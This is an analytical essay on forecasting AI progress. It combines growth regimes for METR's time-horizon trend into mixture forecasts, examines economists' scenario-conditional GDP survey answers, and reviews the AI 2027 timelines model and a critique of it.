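If AI's time horizon on METR's software tasks was 16 hours in May 2026 and doubles every seven months, the older and slower pace, it will reach about 3,700 hours by December 2030. The horizon at 80% success would be roughly a fifth of that, or 740 hours. The moderate scenario requires AI to do almost all five-day jobs, which take about 40 hours. So the moderate scenario is compatible with a considerable slowdown, to the extent that METR's tasks resemble freelance work.

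The scenarios also include robots, creative writing and much else. Someone who expects software skills to keep growing at the present pace might still choose the moderate scenario because they expect slow progress in robotics. Many respondents seem to have reasoned this way. According to Karger and colleagues, those who departed from the literal descriptions usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. So the survey gives direct weights for a forecast of the economy under its own three scenarios. Using it to forecast time horizons would first require an estimate of how likely each growth regime is to lead to each scenario, and the survey contains no data on that.

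### Growth in each scenario

Karger and colleagues also asked for forecasts of the US economy conditional on each scenario, and for unconditional forecasts. The next table gives the median forecasts of average annual growth in gross domestic product (GDP) for 2045 to 2049. The last column averages the three conditional medians, weighted by each group's average probabilities for the scenarios.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Unconditional | Weighted average |
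|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| AI experts | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| General public | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 2.9% |

For 2025 to 2029, the economists' medians were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% in the three scenarios, and 2.5% unconditionally. The unconditional median is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with.

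Even in the rapid scenario, growth would be far below the 30% that some writers have discussed. The economists' most common explanation was that earlier technologies such as electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing populations, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same survey, some respondents whose growth forecasts were in the top fifth expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs whose effects would strongly outweigh these obstacles.

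The economists were also less certain about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median 10th and 90th percentiles for the late 2040s were 1.0% and 7.0%, compared with 0.4% and 5.0% in their unconditional forecasts. A mixture that used only the 3.5% median for the rapid scenario would leave out the possibility of very high growth.

### A coherence check

If a forecaster's probabilities are consistent, the unconditional average must equal the weighted average of the conditional ones:

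m = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + w3·m3,

where m is the unconditional mean, the w's are the weights and m1, m2 and m3 are the means in the three scenarios. With the economists' medians in place of means, the right-hand side is

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.8 + 0.140 × 3.5 = 2.59.

This is close to their unconditional 2.5%. The same calculation for 2025 to 2029 gives 2.47%, again close to 2.5%. The economists' apparently cautious overall forecast therefore follows from what they expect in each scenario. They may still be too cautious about every scenario, which this check could not detect. Karger and colleagues suggest that the historical data on the survey screen may have kept the forecasts too close to past growth.

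A small gap doesn't imply inconsistency, because the equation holds for means but not for medians. Suppose growth has an 86% chance of being 2% and a 14% chance of being 10%. The mean is 3.1%, but the median is 2%, because the high outcome has less than half the probability.

Averaging forecasters' scenario weights and growth forecasts separately causes another discrepancy. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, forecaster A gives the rapid scenario 40% and expects 8% growth in it and 2% otherwise. Forecaster B gives it 10% and expects 6% growth in it and 2.4% otherwise. Their overall means are 4.4% and 2.76%, which average 3.58%. Averaging the weights first (25% and 75%) and then the growth forecasts (7% and 2.2%) gives 3.4%. The second figure is lower because it ignores that A, who thinks the rapid scenario more likely, also expects it to raise growth more.

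The correct method weights each person's conditional forecast by the probability that person gave the scenario. A's 8% then counts four times as much as B's 6%, which makes the rapid component 7.6%. The other component becomes 2.24%, and the mixture is again 3.58%.

The gap is much larger for the AI experts, 3.7% against 3.0%. Skewed forecasts could explain it, since at least a quarter of these experts expected growth of about 10% or more in the rapid scenario. Some may also have kept their unconditional forecasts near the usual growth rate without fully accounting for their answers about the scenarios. The group's medians aren't enough to tell, because the check requires each expert's own answers.

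Karger and colleagues did check individual answers and contacted people whose forecasts looked inconsistent so that they could revise them. They also tested the spread of the forecasts. The respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles only for the unconditional forecast and the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues worked out the spread that these implied for the slow and moderate scenarios together. If p is the weight on the rapid scenario, the implied variance for the rest is

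Vrest = (V + m² − p·(Vrapid + mrapid²))/(1 − p) − mrest²,

where each V is a variance and each m is a mean.

The economists' median 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for growth in 2025 to 2029 are 1.0%, 2.5% and 4.0% unconditionally, and 1.2%, 3.3% and 5.5% in the rapid scenario. If one person held both forecasts, and both were normal distributions, the probability they gave the rapid scenario would determine the variance of growth outside it. That variance is about 1.0 if the probability is 14%, but −1.4 if it is 50%. Since a variance can't be negative, someone who gives the rapid scenario a 50% chance, and is that uncertain about growth within it, can't consistently be so confident about growth overall.

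In the working paper's table, about 6% to 16% of the economists' forecasts failed this test, depending on the question, though the paper's text gives 11% to 21%. Of the general public's forecasts, 22% to 42% failed. Some failures may come from the assumed shape of the curve rather than from confused beliefs. Karger and colleagues dropped all the forecasts that failed before analysing the sources of disagreement.

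### What the economists disagree about

Tom Cunningham, an economist, argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by breaking down the variance of the pooled forecasts. They separated the variance between scenarios from the variance within them, then split each into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters.

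| Source of variance in the economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the outcome inside a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome inside a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

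In the economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about economic effects accounts for 16.1% of the variance and disagreement about the pace of AI for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen within a given scenario.

The 0.3% is so small because the scenarios lead to similar growth, even though the economists disagree about the pace of AI and their weights differ a lot. The decomposition implies that average growth to 2030 is only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others. If one economist gives that scenario 7% and another gives it 20%, their overall forecasts therefore differ by only about 0.13 percentage points. Similarly, replacing the economists' weights in the coherence check with LEAP's median weights, scaled to add up to 100%, raises the growth forecast for the late 2040s only from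 2.6% to 2.7%.

Better evidence about growth within each scenario would therefore improve a GDP forecast more than better weights would. This may not hold for time horizons, where the scenarios differ far more. In the earlier comparison of growth curves, the horizon after three years was 18 hours under one kind of slowdown and 9,900 hours under one kind of acceleration. A shift of 13 percentage points in the weight on acceleration could then change which planning dates look safe.

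The method also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, because the survey asked for percentiles only in the rapid scenario. This limitation favours Karger and colleagues' conclusion. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, any resulting difference in their growth forecasts counts as disagreement about economics. The effect seems small. The medians for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart in 2030, and a rough calculation from the spread of the weights suggests that the effect accounts for about two of the 16.1 percentage points.

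It is harder to rule out that respondents imagined different levels of AI capability within the rapid scenario. The scenario has no upper limit, so some may have imagined AI that barely qualifies and others something far more capable. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of what they count as disagreement about economics could actually be disagreement about AI. They think the effect is limited because respondents' written explanations suggest a broadly shared understanding of the scenarios. They also say that the survey may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. Cunningham's explanation seems most plausible for those people.

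### How the categories shape the weights

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that the probabilities people state depend on how many categories they see, an effect they called partition dependence. People seem to start by dividing the probability equally among the categories and then adjust too little for what they know. The effect was weaker when people knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

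A simple model of the effect is

stated weight = λ·k/n + (1 − λ)·b,

where n is the number of categories on the form, k is the number of them that belong to the regime, b is the person's real belief, and λ measures how strongly the equal split pulls on the answer. If λ is 0, the categories make no difference, and if λ is 1, the person simply divides the probability equally.

Nobody has measured λ for AI scenarios. As an illustration, suppose it was 0.3 for the economists. Their real belief in the rapid scenario would then be (14.0 − 10)/0.7, or 5.7%. The same beliefs would have produced different answers if Karger and colleagues had divided one of the scenarios in two:

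| Categories on the form | Slow, total | Moderate | Rapid, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| Slow split into plateau and slowdown | 43.6% | 44.9% | 11.5% |
| Rapid split into two levels | 36.1% | 44.9% | 19.0% |

The weight on rapid progress ranges from 11.5% to 19%, although nobody's opinion has changed. That range is almost as wide as the gap between the main survey's median and LEAP's, but partition dependence cannot explain the gap, because both surveys used the same three scenarios.

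The choice of categories for AI is largely a matter of taste, and official scenarios differ. Two of the OECD's four paths fall below continuation, compared with only one of the UK's three trajectories. The same respondents would probably put more weight on disappointing progress if a survey used the OECD's list than if it used the UK's.

A related effect appears when people judge each possibility separately. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock, a co-author of the Karger survey, described experiments in which experts judged possible futures for countries such as Canada and Japan. When he divided broad possibilities into more specific scenarios, the experts found so many of them believable that the probabilities they assigned added up to well over one. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

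Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to one but doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose someone gives a plateau 20%, slowdown 30%, continuation 50% and acceleration 25%. The total is 125%, so after division the weight on acceleration is 20%. If the survey asks separately about acceleration from automated research and acceleration from extra computing power, the same person might give each of them 20%. The total is then 140%, and the combined weight on acceleration becomes 29%. Splitting the question has raised that weight by nine percentage points, which is hard to notice in the final weights because they still add up to 100%.

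Asking for weights on published models instead of regimes has similar problems. In early 2023 Epoch AI reviewed models of when transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did) would arrive, and asked its own staff how much weight each model deserved. Among the detailed models, staff gave the highest rating to Ajeya Cotra's, which is based on a comparison with the computing power of biological brains and had a median of 2052. Among the models that used historical base rates, they preferred Davidson's, which had a median after 2100. The poll was a sensible way to summarise one team's opinion of the literature, but staff might well have put more weight on late dates if the list had included more base-rate models. A weight on Cotra's model is also not a weight on any one growth regime, because a model can allow for several.

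### Asking in more than one way

The most direct remedy is to divide the respondents at random and show each half a different set of categories. One half might see slow, moderate and rapid progress, and the other might see the same list with rapid progress split in two. In the model above, the two halves' total weights on rapid progress differ by λ·(2/4 − 1/3), or λ/6. If those weights are 14% and 19%, λ is 0.3, and the formula gives the corrected weight of 5.7%.

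This correction works only with enough respondents. The economists' weights on the rapid scenario had a typical spread of about ten percentage points, so if the 69 economists were split into two halves, the difference between the halves' average weights would have a standard error of about 2.4 points. A measured difference of five points would be consistent with any λ from about 0 to 0.6. With so few respondents, it is safer to average the two halves and report each half's result as well, since the difference between them shows how much the wording matters. Surveys of the public are large enough for the correction, but λ is probably lower for experts than for the public.

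It also helps to ask in stages. Respondents could first say how likely progress is to be faster than now, then divide that probability between different causes, so that the later questions cannot raise the total. The scenario descriptions should be about equally long and vivid, because of the effect of detail that Morgan and Keith described. In the Karger survey, AI in the rapid scenario writes prize-worthy books and negotiates the contracts for them, which is more memorable than AI in the slow scenario topping up an online grocery order.

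A survey can instead ask for percentiles of something measurable, and the forecaster can work out the regime weights afterwards. Suppose a respondent's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the doubling time of the time horizon at the end of 2028 are 3, 5 and 12 months. With the boundaries suggested earlier for continuation, 3.5 and 6 months, drawing straight lines between the percentiles on a logarithmic scale gives about 22% for anything faster than continuation, 36% for continuation, and 42% for slowdown and plateau together. If the forecaster later moves a boundary, anyone can recalculate the weights without a new survey.

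People asked for percentiles usually make their ranges too narrow, which gives too little weight to acceleration and plateau. If a survey lists those two regimes as separate categories, people probably give them too much weight. Asking half the sample for percentiles and the other half for category weights would therefore give the forecaster a plausible low and high value for the weight of each regime.

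## Combining the regimes: a worked example

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when the time horizon will grow from 16 hours to 2,048 hours, about one working year. That is seven doublings, and the first takes four months. This example uses invented weights of 20% on acceleration, 45% on continuation, 25% on slowdown and 10% on a plateau.

### The four components

The formulas for the growth curves give each regime a central arrival time:

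- Acceleration, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last: 4 × (1 − 0.9^7)/0.1 = 20.9 months.
- Continuation: 4 × 7 = 28 months.
- Slowdown, where each doubling takes 25% longer than the last: 4 × (1.25^7 − 1)/0.25 = 60.3 months.
- Plateau with a ceiling of 400 hours: never.

Most of the difference between acceleration and slowdown comes from the later doublings. The seventh takes about two months under acceleration and 15 months under slowdown.

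To allow for uncertainty about speed within each regime, the first three components get a lognormal spread of 0.4. This means that the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4, centred on the logarithm of the central time. The probability of arrival by month t in regime i is

Fi(t) = Φ(ln(t/mi)/0.4),

where mi is the central time and Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Under continuation, for example, there is an 80% chance that the milestone arrives between months 17 and 47.

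Multiplying each component by its weight gives its contribution to the mixture forecast, in percentage points:

| Months from the start | Acceleration | Continuation | Slowdown | Plateau | Chance of arrival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0 | 2.4% |
| 24 | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 28.7% |
| 36 | 18.3 | 33.1 | 2.5 | 0 | 53.8% |
| 48 | 19.6 | 41.0 | 7.1 | 0 | 67.7% |
| 60 | 19.9 | 43.7 | 12.4 | 0 | 76.0% |
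| 84 | 20.0 | 44.9 | 19.9 | 0 | 84.8% |
| 120 | 20.0 | 45.0 | 23.9 | 0 | 88.9% |

(Some rows differ from their totals by 0.1 because of rounding.)

Acceleration accounts for most of the chance of arrival in the first year, although continuation has more than twice its weight. Slowdown contributes almost nothing until the third year but provides nearly all the increase after the fifth.

The total reaches 50% at 33.7 months, so the median is about 34 months. Of those 50 percentage points, 30.5 come from continuation, 17.7 from acceleration and 1.8 from slowdown. The median is later than the central time for continuation because slowdown and plateau together have more weight than acceleration.

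According to a report in The Information about METR's November update, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. If month 0 is May 2026, the four curves predict horizons of 42 to 47 hours in November, too close together for this figure to change the weights.

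### Means and percentiles

The mean arrival time of a mixture is the weighted average of the components' means. The plateau's mean is infinite, so the mixture's mean is infinite too, and would be even if the plateau's weight were 0.1%.

If a forecaster replaces "never" with a distant date, the mean depends more on the choice of date than on what the forecaster knows about AI. The mean is about 95 months if "never" is counted as 50 years and about 155 months if it is counted as 100 years.

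Percentiles have a similar problem at the late end. The chance of arrival climbs towards 90% but never reaches it, so the 90th percentile does not exist. With slightly less weight on the plateau, it would exist but be very sensitive to that weight. If the plateau's weight were 5% and the rest went to continuation, the 90th percentile would be 85 months. With a plateau weight of 9%, it would be 122 months, and at 10% there would be none. So a four-point difference in weight that nobody can justify from data adds three years to the published upper bound.

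A better summary starts with the probability of arrival by fixed dates, such as 29% within two years and 76% within five, and states the 10% chance of "never" next to them. Probabilities by date are defined whatever the plateau's weight. Percentiles are still useful as long as they lie well below the total chance of arrival. In the example, the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles are about 17, 23, 34 and 58 months. If the plateau had more than half the weight, even the median would be undefined.

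A forecaster can also leave out the plateau and report the median arrival time assuming the milestone arrives at all, which is 31 months. This forecast needs a label saying that it is conditional. A reader who mistakes it for the unconditional median will expect the milestone about three months too early and will not know that it may never arrive.

Someone with a cost for every month of waiting needs an average wait. Capping each wait at a fixed length keeps the average finite. With a ten-year cap, it is about 46 months. The cap affects the result, but it is based on the user's planning period rather than a guess about when "never" happens.

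### How far a change in weight moves the forecast

If the forecaster moves ten percentage points of probability from continuation to the plateau, the median arrival time rises from about 34 months to about 39, and the chance of arrival within five years falls from 76% to 66%.

A general rule gives the effect of any small change in the weights. If a weight e moves from regime j to regime i, the sum gains e·Fi(t) and loses e·Fj(t), so the probability of arrival by month t changes by

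e·(Fi(t) − Fj(t)).

Because Fi and Fj both lie between 0 and 1, moving ten points of weight from regime i to regime j changes the chance of arrival by a given date by at most ten points.

Percentiles have no such limit. Let q be a percentile of the original forecast, such as the median, and let f(q) be the density there, meaning the probability of arrival per month around month q. After the change, the cumulative probability at q is off by e·(Fi(q) − Fj(q)). Moving q by a small amount d changes the cumulative probability by about f(q)·d. To get back to the original level, the two changes have to cancel:

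f(q)·d + e·(Fi(q) − Fj(q)) = 0, so d = −e·(Fi(q) − Fj(q))/f(q).

The density at the median is 0.0174, or 1.74 percentage points per month. The cumulative probability of arrival by the median is 0.88 under acceleration, 0.68 under continuation and 0.07 under slowdown, the three components in which arrival is possible. The table below uses these values to show the effect of moving one percentage point of weight.

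| One point of weight moves | Change in the median, months | Change in the chance within five years, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| from continuation to acceleration | −0.12 | +0.02 |
| from continuation to slowdown | +0.35 | −0.48 |
| from continuation to plateau | +0.39 | −0.97 |
| from acceleration to plateau | +0.51 | −1.00 |
| from slowdown to plateau | +0.04 | −0.50 |

Forecasters who disagree about whether progress will slow down or stop can publish nearly the same median. They differ only in the chance they give to arrival after several years.

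The formula for percentiles is accurate only for small changes. For the shift of ten points of weight from continuation to the plateau, it gives a median 3.9 months later, but the exact figure is 5.2 months. As the median moves later, the probability density around it falls, so each additional point of weight moves it further. For changes of more than a few points, recalculating the whole forecast is safer.

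Low density also explains why a median moves most when it falls between two peaks. Suppose only acceleration and slowdown are possible, each with a weight of one half and a narrower spread of 0.2. The distribution has one peak around 20 months and another just under 60. Its median is 35.5 months, in a gap where the density is less than 0.2 percentage points per month. Moving one percentage point of weight from acceleration to slowdown pushes the median to 40 months. The same change in the original example moves the median by about half a month.

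In the two-peak case, a forecaster who reports "about three years" names a time when the milestone is very unlikely to arrive. A trivial change of opinion would noticeably change that estimate but lower the chance of arrival within three years by only one percentage point. Reporting the two peaks and their weights would serve readers better than any single date.

### Adding probabilities or averaging percentiles

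Another common way to combine distributions is to average their percentiles (called quantiles when expressed as fractions). The combined median is then the weighted average of the components' medians, and the same holds for every other percentile. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that, with equal weights, this method gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always gives a narrower distribution.

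Averaging percentiles fails in this example because every percentile of the plateau component is infinite. The forecaster can make the comparison only by leaving out the plateau and scaling the other weights up to 22%, 50% and 28%.

| If the milestone arrives, months | Adding probabilities | Averaging percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 16 | 21 |
| Median | 31 | 35 |
| 90th percentile | 71 | 59 |
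| Mean | 38 | 38 |
| Standard deviation | 24 | 16 |

The percentile average has the same mean as the mixture, as Lichtendahl and colleagues showed, but it loses much of both tails. Its 90th percentile is 59 months. Yet slowdown has a 28% weight and half of its arrivals come after month 60, so that regime alone puts 14% of the probability after month 60. Averaging percentiles blends the regimes into one intermediate regime, much as averaging the growth curves does, which is wrong if exactly one of the regimes will turn out to be true.

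Averaging percentiles makes more sense for combining the complete forecasts of several people. Suppose two forecasters give distributions with the same shape, but one is centred on 2029 and the other on 2031. Averaging their probabilities produces a wider distribution than either forecaster's. Averaging their percentiles keeps the shape and centres it on 2030, which seems more reasonable if they disagree only because each has made a small error.

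The evidence on which method performs better is mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both on forecasts of economic growth and inflation from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Averaging percentiles did better whether the averaged probabilities were overconfident or underconfident. But Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, examined 49 studies of expert judgement and found that averaging percentiles made the combined forecasts more informative but statistically less accurate. A test at the 5% level would reject the accuracy of the percentile averages in 28 of the 49 studies, compared with an expected two or three if all of them were accurate.

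Cooke's result is probably more relevant to AI milestones. Economic growth and inflation seldom stray far from their usual range, so a narrow forecast does well most of the time. The regimes here differ by years, so a forecast that is too narrow could exclude the actual outcome.

Averaging percentiles handles a chance of "never" badly, even when the forecasts are complete. Suppose one person gives "never" a probability of 10% and another gives it 40%. The second person's percentiles are infinite from the 60th upwards, so the averaged percentiles are too. The combined chance of "never" is therefore 40%, however little weight the second person has. The group should instead average the probabilities of "never" first, which gives 25% with equal weights, and then average percentiles only for the arrival dates.

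Taking a median across forecasts has the opposite effect. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* proposes ranking the cumulative probabilities at each value and taking the middle one, which is a sensible protection against one expert's mistake. Applied to the four weighted regimes, however, it returns the continuation component at every date and discards the other three. Acceleration always gives the highest probability of arrival, followed by continuation, slowdown and plateau, and the middle of this ranking falls within continuation's 45%.

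Trimming has a similar drawback. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes a "trimmed opinion pool" that removes some forecasts before adding the rest. Trimming the two extremes here would remove the earliest arrivals and the possibility of a plateau from the forecast.

### When a weighted sum is too wide

Statisticians call the weighted sum of distributions a linear pool. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011) proved in *Combining Predictive Distributions* that if several different forecasts each have the right spread, a linear pool of them is too wide. Whether this well-known objection applies to a mixture forecast depends on what its components represent.

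The proof starts with the probability that a forecast gave to outcomes no higher than the actual one. If a forecast gave 30% to arrival by month 24 and the milestone arrives in month 24, this value is 0.3. Over many forecasts with the right probabilities, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their variance is 1/12. A smaller variance means outcomes land near the middle of the forecasts too often, so the forecasts are too wide.

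A linear pool's probability integral transform (PIT) value, the probability it gave to outcomes at or below the one observed, is the weighted average of its components' PIT values. A calibrated forecast's PIT values have a variance of 1/12, and averaging values that are not perfectly correlated reduces that variance. If two equally weighted, calibrated forecasts have PIT values with a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the pool's PIT values is three-quarters of 1/12. The pool is then too wide even though both forecasts are calibrated.

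Gneiting and Ranjan describe two forecasters who illustrate this. The outcome varies around a centre that changes from case to case. One forecaster knows the centre each time and correctly gives a bell curve around it with a variance of 1. The other knows only the long-run average and correctly gives a wider curve with a variance of 2. Both are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as their probabilities imply. Mixing the two curves equally gives an average variance of 1.75, although the first forecaster's information supports a variance of 1, because the second forecaster adds width but no information.

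Growth regimes are different because each component is meant to be right only if its regime holds. The continuation component gives a 97% chance of arrival within five years, while the full forecast gives 76%. Anyone who accepts the full forecast must consider 97% far too high for the overall probability. If each component is right given its regime, and the weights are right, the weighted sum is the right distribution and is not too wide.

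Gneiting and Ranjan also observe that adding distributions tends to increase the spread, which helps when the components are too narrow. Each regime alone is too narrow as an overall forecast because it leaves out the others.

Their objection does apply when the components are complete forecasts. An organisation might ask five analysts for forecasts that each cover all four regimes, then combine them as a mixture. If the analysts are well calibrated and have different information, the mixture will be too wide. If they are overconfident, as people usually are when they give ranges, the extra width may improve the forecast.

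The sum can also be too wide if a component's spread already includes changes of regime. This would happen if the forecaster based the spread of the continuation component on Farmer and Lafond's forecast errors. Narrowing the component corrects this. If the spread in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the 10th percentile moves from 17 months to 20 and the median from 34 to 31.

Statistical corrections for excess width can do harm here. Gneiting and Ranjan, for example, recommend the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the combined probability through an adjustable curve. A simple version turns a probability x into 3x² − 2x³, which leaves 50% unchanged but raises 90% to 97.2%. In the example, it would cut the chance of "never" from 10% to 2.8%, even though the forecaster had learned nothing about plateaus.

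With enough past cases, forecasters can estimate the weights and check the width directly. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the weighted sum to the timing of weather events and notes that forecasters usually estimate the weight from past forecasts and their outcomes. Weather provides many of these, but AI will reach a one-year time horizon at most once, so nobody can estimate the weights or corrections for that forecast in the same way.

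### A sensitivity table to publish

Nobody can check the width of the forecast in advance, so readers need to see how much that width depends on each assumption. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption changed | Chance within two years | Median, months | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 34 | 76% |
| Weights: ten points from continuation to acceleration | 32% | 32 | 76% |
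| Weights: ten points from continuation to slowdown | 25% | 38 | 71% |
| Weights: ten points from continuation to plateau | 25% | 39 | 66% |
| Starting doubling time: 3.6 months | 35% | 30 | 79% |
| Starting doubling time: 7 months | 5% | 59 | 51% |
| Curve: each doubling 20% shorter under acceleration | 33% | 33 | 76% |
| Curve: each doubling 10% longer under slowdown | 32% | 30 | 85% |
| Curve: plateau at 4,096 hours | 31% | 31 | 85% |
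| Spread within each regime: 0.2 | 25% | 31 | 77% |
| Milestone: 512 hours | 52% | 23 | 88% |
| Milestone: 8,192 hours | 17% | 44 | 62% |
| Present horizon: 37 hours | 41% | 27 | 85% |
| Present horizon: 7 hours | 21% | 40 | 67% |
| Present horizon: 2 hours | 13% | 49 | 58% |

The starting doubling time has the largest effect because it scales every arrival time proportionally, whereas changing the shape of one curve affects only that regime's part of the forecast. The 3.6-month figure comes from The Information's account of METR's latest results, as Faisal relays it, and the seven-month figure is the pace Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025. Using seven months instead of 3.6 adds more than two years to the median.

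The choice of method for analysing the same data affects the pace much less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating the human task times as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. In the example, a 10% change moves the median by about three months. However, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks. This possible bias remains untested, and correcting for it could change the doubling time.

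The present horizon is much less certain. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which gives the 7-hour and 37-hour rows. Accounting for people's failed attempts would also raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. These errors can leave the doubling time almost unchanged, because multiplying every horizon by the same factor doesn't change their growth rate.

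The 2-hour row uses OpenAI's internal research tasks instead of METR's suite. In October the company's agents succeeded on 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Extending a logistic curve through these two figures puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours. This estimate is rough, and the doubling time for such work may not be four months. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Each tenfold reduction in the present horizon adds about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months under continuation.

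The row for faster acceleration has a small effect on the median, but if each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, the chance of arrival within 12 months rises from 2% to 6%. A 12-month column would be useful to someone preparing for very early arrival.

The row for a higher plateau shows why the forecaster has to publish the ceiling as well as the weight. With a ceiling of 4,096 hours, growth still levels off, but the horizon passes 2,048 hours in month 32 on the central path. The chance of never passing 2,048 hours therefore falls from 10% to zero, even though the weights are the same.

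Some evidence could justify changing more than one row. For example, METR found faster progress at Anthropic and, in a passage thezvi quotes, is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. A forecaster who expects the pace to keep rising could move ten points from continuation to acceleration, which would bring the median forward by about one month. Another might see a single jump in pace and shorten the starting doubling time instead. Halving it to two months would cut the median to 17 months, but a doubling time measured in 2026 probably already includes part of the jump.

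Changing one assumption at a time also hides how errors in the same direction compound. A seven-month doubling time adds 25 months to the median, and a milestone of 8,192 hours adds 10. Together they add 43, because the slower pace also applies to the two extra doublings. The published table should therefore include at least one pessimistic and one optimistic combination that the forecaster considers plausible.

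## The AI 2027 timelines model and its revisions

The AI 2027 timelines model is the best-known AI forecast with published weights on growth regimes. Its code is public, critics have examined it closely, and its modellers have revised and then replaced it. Readers can therefore work out how much of the forecast came from the weights rather than from other modelling choices.

### The April 2025 model

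Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a leading AI company would first have a superhuman coder. They used two methods, and the simpler one extends METR's time horizon. Each simulation goes through five steps:

1. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success, METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and draws a doubling time from a range centred on 4.5 months.
2. It draws the horizon that a superhuman coder needs.
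3. It picks a growth regime according to the weights and calculates how long the horizon takes to reach that level.
4. It adds time, typically four months, for making the system fast and cheap enough.
5. It shortens the total to allow for AI's help with research, then takes off about a month because companies have better systems internally than they have released.

The two modellers disagreed most about the required horizon. Lifland thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real projects. He raised the requirement to ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years, because METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than real work, and the people METR timed were not the best experts and didn't know the code. Jurkovic noted that these people had a horizon of only about 90 minutes themselves, and settled on a month and a half.

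They were much closer on the weights. Lifland gave continuation 45%, acceleration 45% and slowdown 10%, while Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%. They gave the same reasons for their weights and did not explain the five-point difference.

The AI 2027 timelines forecast gave two reasons to expect acceleration. The first was that the horizon had doubled every 3.5 months since 2024, compared with every seven months since 2019, though the forecast acknowledged that there were few data points. The second was that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The forecast said this might not hold for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. For slowdown, it mentioned only that each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length. It gave no separate argument for continuation.

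The recent speed-up also influenced the doubling time in the AI 2027 timelines model. The 4.5-month estimate is based on both the seven-month trend and the faster recent ones, and the model uses the same range in every regime. That range suits acceleration, where the latest pace is the right place to start. But if the doubling time is constant, the whole record is better evidence than the last year, and it gives a figure closer to seven months. The continuation component therefore assumes faster growth than METR's long record supports.

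The next table gives a rough calculation for each regime with Lifland's median settings, counting from April 2025.

| Regime | Weight | Progress needed, in months at the 2024 pace | Arrival after research feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | 45% | 41 | December 2026 |
| Continuation | 45% | 77 | July 2028 |
| Slowdown | 10% | 172 | August 2032 |

The AI Futures Project later published the model's own dates, January 2027 under acceleration and September 2028 under continuation, which are close to those from the rough version. In the full simulation, Lifland's median was August 2027, with an 80% interval from October 2025 to 2039.

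Neither modeller treated this as final. Lifland put more weight on the RE-Bench method, which had a median of December 2028. After considering factors outside both models, he gave 2030 as his overall median, and Jurkovic gave 2028. Lifland's adjustment for these factors added more time than most later changes to the model did.

### titotal's objections

titotal, a computational physicist, objected first to the accelerating curve. Many curves grow faster than an exponential, and the modellers had not explained why they chose one on which each doubling takes exactly 10% less time. On that curve, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes 37% less progress than going from one day to two. titotal doubted that longer tasks get easier for AI at all, because tutorials and worked examples are plentiful for week-long jobs and rare for year-long ones. The 10% was also the same in every simulation,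 although the modellers varied most of the other important numbers.

The modellers had also argued that progress was accelerating because companies were releasing models sooner after training than before. But as titotal pointed out, if older models had waited longer for release, release dates make recent progress look faster than it was, which weakens the case for acceleration. The modellers withdrew the argument.

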